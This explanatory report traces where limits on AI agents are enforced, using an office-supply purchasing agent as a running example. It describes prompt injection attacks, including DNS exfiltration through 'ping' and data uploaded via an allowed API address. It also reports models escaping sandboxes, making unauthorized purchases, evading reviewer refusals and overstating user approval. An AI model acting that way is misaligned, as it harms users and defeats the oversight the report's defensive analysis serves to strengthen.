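# Where limits on AI agents' actions are enforced: models, identity providers, cloud platforms, payment networks and the services agents use

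## What is an enforcement point, and where can one stand between an agent and its effects?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and making calls to outside software, for example to search a database, edit a file, send an email or place an order. Companies that deploy agents want to limit these calls, as they limit what employees and ordinary programs can do. A limit is enforced only where software can stop an action that breaks it, and security engineers call such a place an enforcement point. An agent's action usually passes through several enforcement points run by different organisations: the company that trained the model, the company that uses the agent, its cloud and identity suppliers, and whoever runs the system where the action takes effect.

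Take a company that uses an agent to buy office supplies. The agent may spend up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month, and it may buy from three approved suppliers only. The company is the agent's operator, meaning that it set the agent up, chose its tools and gave it credentials. One morning an office manager types that the printers are nearly out of paper and asks for ten boxes. The order then takes this route:

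| Step | What happens | Who runs the software | How they could stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The office manager types into the company's assistant | The operator | Turn away staff who have no purchasing role |
| Model | The model reads the request and some product pages, then writes out a proposed order | The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Train the model to decline, or block its output |
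| Runtime | The software around the model picks up the proposal and prepares to carry it out | Usually the operator, sometimes the model provider | Leave the call unexecuted |
| Token | The runtime asks for a short-lived credential for the supplier's ordering system | An identity provider that the supplier trusts | Withhold the credential, or issue a narrower one |
| Gateway | The call passes through a server that checks traffic to outside tools | The operator, often on a cloud platform | Reject the call, or hold it for a person to approve |
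| Shop | The supplier's system receives the order | The supplier | Refuse the order |
| Payment | The shop charges the company's card | The payment network and the bank that issued the card | Decline the charge |

Real deployments skip some of these steps. For example, an agent using a web browser may fill in the supplier's checkout page with a saved card, in which case there is no separate token for the order and perhaps no gateway.

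The model is separate from the runtime that executes its requests. Speaking of a model "buying" things hides this separation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments (here the supplier, the item and the quantity). OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes it, the application sends back the result, and the model either answers or returns another tool call.

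Either the model provider or its customer may run the runtime. Anthropic executes web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search calls on its own servers, and the customer's program normally learns of them afterwards. But the company says the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that customers define and execute themselves, and an ordering tool would almost certainly be one of those. With these tools, the model provider sends a proposed call, and the operator's code determines what happens to it.

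The token commonly follows OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the main way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

### Deciding, enforcing and identifying

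Deciding whether an action may go ahead and stopping it are separate jobs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns them to separate components. In NIST's *Glossary* for its zero-trust guidance, a policy decision point "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies", and a policy enforcement point applies those decisions when a request arrives. At the purchasing company's gateway, the enforcement point is the code that holds the call. The decision point may be a separate service that stores the rules, looks up the month's spending and returns allow or deny. Different organisations can run the two components, and a "deny" has no effect unless an enforcement point carries it out.

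The location of an enforcement point also matters. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares it to an airport checkpoint, which passengers pass through once and are then trusted in the area near the gates. The checkpoint cannot apply any further rule to what happens behind it, so NIST favours moving checks close to what they protect and keeping the trusted area behind them small. For example, if the gateway approves a $480 order and the shop then adds $35 for delivery, the $515 card charge takes the agent over its limit even though the gateway worked correctly.

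Each enforcement point has to check two things that people often confuse, who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may take this particular action (authorization). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish them because they fail separately. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making. If the purchasing agent orders a $450 games console from an approved supplier, every identity check succeeds, because it is the company's agent using the company's token and card. The authorization check still has to determine whether a games console is an office supply.

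Surapani and colleagues want that question asked at each tool call, in place of broad trust granted when the agent starts up. They also insist that the model's choice to call a tool is an input to an authorization decision, not the decision itself.

### The reference monitor

The theory behind these checks is about fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) identified the main threat as a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data he has no right to see. The panel he wrote for recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be pictured as a grid, with users and programs down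 the side, files and devices across the top, and operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the check can disable it. It must run every time, and any exempt programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

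These are hard to satisfy, and the Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the period, failed on all of them. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write a device, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

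Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, corresponds to Anderson's second condition and requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers an earlier approval. For example, an order that the purchasing agent was allowed to place on the 3rd may take its monthly total past the $2,000 limit if placed on the 28th.

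Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. It mainly limits the damage when something goes wrong. The purchasing agent, for example, would get a credential that can place orders at three shops, instead of the finance director's login. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for basing access on permission rather than exclusion. By that principle, a list of three approved suppliers is better than a list of banned ones, because someone soon complains when a mistake in the approved list blocks a good order, but a gap in the banned list may go unnoticed for a long time.

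Recent work applies the reference monitor to agents with few changes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who can influence everything the agent reads and who knows the security policy, but who cannot bypass a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. Older monitors typically checked whether a program could open a file, whereas the monitor in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) checks whether a specific machine-generated action may receive temporary authorization under the customer's current mandate.

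A monitor can also span several enforcement points, such as tool gateways and the proxies that outgoing traffic passes through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, allows this provided that together the points check every security-relevant action before it happens and that nothing can bypass them. These conditions are hard to meet when the points belong to different companies. The Air Force could in principle control a whole machine, but nobody controls the whole path from the office manager to the bank, and neither the operator nor the shop can inspect the other's code.

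### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Even a check that always runs can approve the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler (a program that translates code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the necessary permission, and the company lost its billing information.

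No component malfunctioned, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. His remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler this reference instead of a file name, so the compiler never uses its own authority to carry out a user's request.

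The purchasing agent is in the compiler's position. It acts with the company's token and card, but it also reads text by people who have no authority over the company's money, such as whoever writes the product listings. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content for the agent to read and follow. Suppose a listing on an approved supplier's site contains invisible text with an instruction to add a $90 "handling kit" to every order. If the agent follows it, the order can still be under $500, go to an approved supplier and carry a valid token. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way round authorization because the agent follows instructions from outside content using the user's authority. The shop's system is both the place where the order takes effect and a source of text that the agent reads.

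In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on a boundary between the two that the model does not enforce. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate includes hidden text telling the model to approve the application.

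The name invites comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent this by having the database treat whatever the form contains as data. David C doubts that anyone will find an equivalent for current models, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises assuming that an attacker may get direct use of any tool the model can call, and constraining those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input.

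One of the eleven attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* exploited a single command that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could run without human approval. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running "ping", a harmless-looking command that tests whether another computer responds. A researcher hid instructions in a code file, and the agent followed them, reading secret keys from the developer's machine and sending them out inside the address lookup that "ping" performs.

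Telling agents to ignore every instruction in outside content would not work either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that agents need some of those instructions. For example, an agent has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. The purchasing agent should take account of a shop's minimum order of five boxes but ignore the handling kit, even though both appear as ordinary sentences on a supplier's page.

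### What is new with agents

Hardy's compiler did the same thing each time, so an engineer could trace the fault and redesign the interface. In an agent, a probabilistic component chooses the action after reading text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such a component makes a poor reference monitor. It might correctly deny forbidden requests 99% of the time, but an attacker can search for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy. Testing can't provide that proof either. As Anderson remarked of the teams hired to break into 1970s computers, their failure showed only that the system's security was unknown.

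*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model itself as a potential attacker of the monitor, like Anderson's malicious user. A monitor that the agent can reach therefore has to withstand attacks by the agent. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some safeguards reduced, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

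Policies for agents are also harder to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that someone asks to comment on one issue in a software project. Under least privilege, the agent would have access only to that page and its comment box, but those permissions make sense only once the person has typed the request, and the next request may need different ones. Booth and colleagues at NIST ask the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

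The purchasing agent is an easier case than most because ordinary code can compare a total with $500, add up a month's orders and look for a name on a list of three. It is harder for such code to judge whether an item counts as "office supplies" or whether the company wanted the handling kit. Enforcing a policy also doesn't ensure that the policy captures what the company meant.

A limit is binding if an order that breaks it fails no matter what the model writes. The model provider influences what the model proposes, and sometimes runs the software that carries it out. The operator, the identity provider and the gateway come next. The supplier and the bank come last and can still refuse the order, though they know much less about what the office manager asked for. Which of these parties can make a limit binding, and could the model provider do it alone?

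## Can a model, or a second model watching it, be relied on to keep to its permissions?

A model provider can try to enforce a limit inside the model by training it to tell which instructions carry authority and to decline the rest. The provider can also have a second model review each action before it runs. Both methods improved a great deal during 2026 but still fail at a measurable rate. On their own, they make it likely but not certain that the purchasing agent will keep to its limit of $500 an order.

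### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model receives text as one long sequence, with labels that show where each part came from. The operator's rules usually arrive in a system or developer message, the office manager's request in a user message, and a supplier's product page in the result of a tool call. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. It should treat a tool result as information with no authority of its own. If the operator has written "never spend more than $500 on one order", neither a message from the office manager saying "ignore it this once" nor text on a product page can lift the limit.

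To teach a model to put higher-ranking instructions first, a provider builds many conversations in which a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one, and rewards the model for following the higher one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini, a small model, this way. Its score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and on conflicts between developer and user messages from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model became slightly less useful in ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

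OpenAI also trains models to attack its agents, and its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this works for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model drafts a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the agent on it. The attacking model then reads the agent's reasoning, revises the instruction and tries again. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. One successful attack hid its instruction in an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

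OpenAI generated the training attacks for GPT-5.6 with a model called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which come in through emails, web pages and files. By September the failure rates were 0.01% and 0.21%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

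These last figures probably overstate the model's resistance to attack, because both its training and the test used attacks produced by GPT-Red's methods. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a check with 1,810 attacks chosen from its own prompt injection arena. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

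### Attack rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic's models show a similar improvement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives those for Opus 4.7. VentureBeat covered Opus 4.6 in two settings.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
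|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts | Anthropic |

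The rows aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and settings differ. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. The model never failed at coding, but it eventually failed most of the time when it had to work through a screen. A purchasing agent that clicks through a supplier's checkout page is closer to the second case. The chance of a breach in a real company also depends on how often attackers try and what other safeguards are in place, so none of these percentages measures it.

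Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely over enough attempts. Suppose a listing on a supplier's site contains a hidden instruction, and the purchasing agent follows it once in every 1,000 readings. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* readings is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 readings and 63% for 1,000. At one reading per order, a company that places 20 orders a month would take about four years to reach 1,000 readings, but an attacker whose listing attracts agents from 1,000 companies would reach that number after one order from each.

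The same formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. For Opus 4.5, where a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, it predicts a success rate of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan found 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%, but the success rate could not rise above 10%, however many attempts the attacker made.

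Other factors have the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. Companies that use the same model also share its weaknesses, so a text that fools one purchasing agent will probably fool many. The average rate matters less to an operator than whether its own agent is among the weak cases, which it usually can't find out before an attacker does.

### Going past a limit without an attacker

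An agent may also exceed its permissions without being attacked, because doing so lets it finish its task. Anthropic tests for this in sandboxes (isolated environments) that its researchers have deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, the newest, in 3.1%.

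Anthropic published a related evaluation, Siren, on 24 November. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. The tasks were routine, and the models ran without the protections included in Anthropic's products. The models tried to cross the environment's boundaries less often when they were told its rules explicitly.

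That is a large improvement in a few months, but it may not fully carry over outside testing. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

OpenAI ran tests that more closely resemble the purchasing agent's work. It put its models into realistic email, sales and browsing software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra at 6.8%. When OpenAI added a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI built these tasks to provoke mistakes, so an ordinary office should see fewer, but every task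 could be completed safely.

### A second model that reviews each action

A provider can have a second model check an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent can read files and make edits inside the user's project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands or calling outside tools, go to a classifier, a model that labels each one "allow" or "block".

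The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls so that text hidden in a web page never reaches the classifier. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the classifier reasons about the call in a second pass before deciding. A blocked agent is given the reason and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

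Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

- On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.
- On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17% and so caught about 83%.
- On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%.

The second set matters most but is the smallest. Its 17% miss rate represents nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic could have reduced misses by using only the first pass, which let through 6.6% of the overeager actions. But that pass also blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and users would be unlikely to tolerate an interruption at about every twelfth step.

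In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when someone asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The purchasing agent would have the same difficulty if the office manager told it to "sort out the printers", because the instruction doesn't make clear whether it may buy a new one for $480.

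Later tests gave better figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very wide. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

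Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent reviewer on, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

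Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a scenario reveals less than trying a new one. Zero successes in 72 scenarios would still be unsurprising if about 4% of new scenarios succeeded. Anthropic's latest models gave way to only 0.09% of the attacks even with no reviewer, so the reviewer had little to catch, and most of the protection in this test came from the way Anthropic had trained the agent.

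An agent may also try to get round a reviewer's denial. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after its reviewer had refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting something very similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the agents instead met a warning from the surrounding software, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

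### When the harmful instruction comes from the user

Training and review both assume that the user's wishes are the standard. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested a case where that assumption fails. In a controlled internal exercise, the researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included a harmful step. Anthropic ran the same instructions 25 times, and the model carried them out 24 times.

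The model could not detect that somebody else had written the employee's message. The instruction hierarchy did not help, because the message came from the user, whose instructions the model has been trained to follow. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would not flag the action either, since the two match. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

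The same trick would work on the office manager. A fraudster posing as a colleague could send her a paragraph to paste into the assistant, with an instruction halfway down to order from a new supplier. To the model, this would look like an authorised member of staff choosing a supplier. Ordinary code that checked orders against a list of three approved suppliers would reject the order, whoever had typed the instruction.

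Some models also accept claims of authorization they can't verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that Mythos 5.1 does this somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. In under 0.01% of the internal uses Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 either worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had approved, or started other agents with the checks turned off.

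### Compliance is not enforcement

The case against relying on any of these safeguards is that an attacker can search for the rare cases in which they fail, as Christodorescu and colleagues argued about using a model as a reference monitor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, objects to AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wants his coding agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. The same objection applies to a second model, because it is also probabilistic. Even the "hard deny" rules in auto mode, for actions that the classifier should never approve, depend on the classifier recognising those actions.

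Model providers largely agree that a model can't be relied on to keep to its permissions. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective attacks resembled social engineering. One of them, an ordinary-looking work email about restructuring, succeeded in half of the tests. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages, because recognising them is about as hard as recognising a lie.

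A model can, however, detect problems that fixed rules miss. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude once chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. A rule against granting administrative roles would also have caught it, but would have blocked every legitimate grant too. The purchasing agent's rules don't detect that the $450 games console isn't an office supply, but a model could.

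Models also keep improving, as they did in 2026. But a new version can get worse in one respect while improving in others, as Mythos 5.1's credulity shows, so an operator who changes models has to test again.

Sometimes a model is the only defence available. A browser agent has to read unvetted pages, often while logged in to its user's accounts, and no list of rules covers every instruction a page might contain. Anthropic says it built auto mode for cases where it can't restrict the agent's environment. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar mixture of defences for its own agent. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules restrict which addresses the agent can contact, while a model reviews proposed actions and is meant to require confirmation before high-impact ones.

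This reply shows why companies need the model's judgement, but that judgement still isn't a limit. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers but expects some to fool the worker anyway, so the refund system caps the amount. A company needs both protections against the $90 "handling kit". The kit breaks none of the fixed rules, so only the model is likely to leave it out of the basket. If the model is fooled, a cap in ordinary code still limits the loss to $500 an order and $2,000 a month.

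## What can a model provider enforce in the software around the model?

A model provider that also runs the agent product controls the runtime and can write limits there in ordinary code. Such a limit holds whatever the model proposes, because the software never gives the agent the file, network connection or password it would need to break the limit. Anthropic calls this containment and applies it differently in the claude.ai chat service, Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work.

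### How Anthropic contains its agents

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks a program from using any file or network connection that the sandbox's rules don't allow. A virtual machine isolates the program further. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and it can access only the files that the real computer shares with it.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Who has to judge its actions |
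|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | Nobody |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, in a sandbox | Can read files, but can change them only in the project folder; no network by default | A user who can read commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user shares, Claude's settings folder and approved network addresses | Nobody, because the boundary is always on |

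Anthropic based each design partly on what its users can judge. Claude Code can ask developers to approve a command because they can usually tell what it will do. Most Cowork users can't, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to assess a line of code that deletes files.

Suppose the office manager ran the purchasing agent in Cowork. She could give it read-only access to the folder containing the list of approved suppliers, let it read and write, or let it read and write but not delete. With read-only access, a hidden instruction on a product page could not make the agent add a fourth supplier to the list. The agent could still try to order from a supplier that isn't on the list, because the setting protects the file but doesn't check orders. Administrators can also restrict which folders staff may share.

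Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the password store on the user's computer. The virtual machine gets a token with narrower permissions that works for one session only, and revoking it does not affect the user's own login. Because the credentials never enter the virtual machine, they can't leak from it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

Containment would also have stopped the attack in the exercise where a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. The instructions included reading the employee's cloud access keys and sending them to an outside address. A rule that prevented Claude from reading the keys or sending the message would have worked even if no one knew who wrote the instructions.

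The standard isolation tools in Anthropic's products have worked, and the failures came from software the company had built around them. Three vulnerabilities reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a settings file containing a command, which Claude Code ran on startup. Running code before asking the user violated Anderson's second condition, that the check must run every time. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing such files.

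Anthropic has also moved some parts of Cowork outside the virtual machine for practical reasons. At first the whole agent ran inside, and no component outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and left inside only the code that the agent executes. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, which link the agent to tools on the same computer, and administrators decide which of them to allow. An ordering tool that ran as a local MCP server would not be subject to the virtual machine's limits.

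### Permission prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user before every edit, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's later study is better evidence of carelessness, because its paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through.

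Adding the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about work inside the sandbox. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but a person has a better chance of reading 16 prompts than 100. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the point where the agent goes wrong, which becomes harder to spot as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

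Users can also approve more than they realize when they answer a prompt. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* recounts how Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had expected it to check with him first, but he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time". If the office manager ticked "allow always" for her first order of paper, nobody would review the next one.

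Google has tried to close this gap in its Gemini agent. A component called the Action Safety Agent is meant to ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, even after a user has chosen "Always allow" for a site or tool. According to Google, it compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the details of the proposed action. It still has to identify which actions are high-impact, which a rule that stops every purchase would not need to do.

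### Limits on where data can go

An agent needs a network connection to order paper, so providers often allow some addresses and block the rest. Cowork's list of approved addresses included the one for Anthropic's own API (the interface programs use to reach its models), because the product can't work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic that data could leave through this address. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The virtual machine worked as designed. The program checking outgoing traffic let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

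Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as permission to use every function reachable at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. In this case, the reachable functions included uploading files to anyone's account. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a check inside the virtual machine that rejects any API request without that session's own token.

The purchasing company would face the same problem with its suppliers. If it allows a supplier's web address, the agent can order paper there, but it may also be able to change the delivery address, save a new card or start a subscription. A rule based on web addresses can keep the agent away from every other shop, but it can't distinguish a $50 order from a $5,000 one.

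OpenAI's Safe Url addresses a narrower kind of leak. A web address can contain data, and the site's owner can read the whole address in the site's logs. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent open a link that includes, say, a customer's email address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

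Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address is already public. OpenAI keeps an index of web addresses, which a crawler collects without access to any user's conversations. If the address an agent is about to open is in the index, it is unlikely to contain that user's private data, and the agent can load it automatically. If not, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool. The check guards only against data leaking through the address. A public page can still mislead the agent, and the $90 "handling kit" could appear on such a page.

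Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, goes further by removing many of the connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request out of OpenAI's network. It also can't download files, fetch images from the web, or use Deep Research or agent mode.

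Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it does not depend on an AI system's judgement. He considers an agent dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and Lockdown Mode targets the third. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

OpenAI acknowledges several gaps in its help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*:

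- Hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and can make its answer wrong.
- The setting has no effect on network access in Codex.
- In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to leave on, and any of these can still leak data.
- A user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat, so it restrains the model but not the person.

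The mode would be of little use to the purchasing agent, because it makes shopping agents unavailable on personal accounts and on business accounts that customers set up themselves.

All these boundaries also depend on someone configuring them correctly. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the much more serious July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now cuts its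 training systems off from the internet entirely and has its strongest models try to break out of them.

### What limits do Dots and Gemini have now?

OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are personal agents that keep working between conversations, and each has its own cloud computer. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a separate check that runs before a dot acts, and Custom Rules, which let users set what the dot may do without asking.

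When an OpenAI dot looks for useful information that nobody has asked for, its research tools can read connected sources and save private notes, but they can't send messages, change content or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can override these limits. Administrators of enterprise accounts can also separately switch off a dot's browser, network access and use of a cloud computer.

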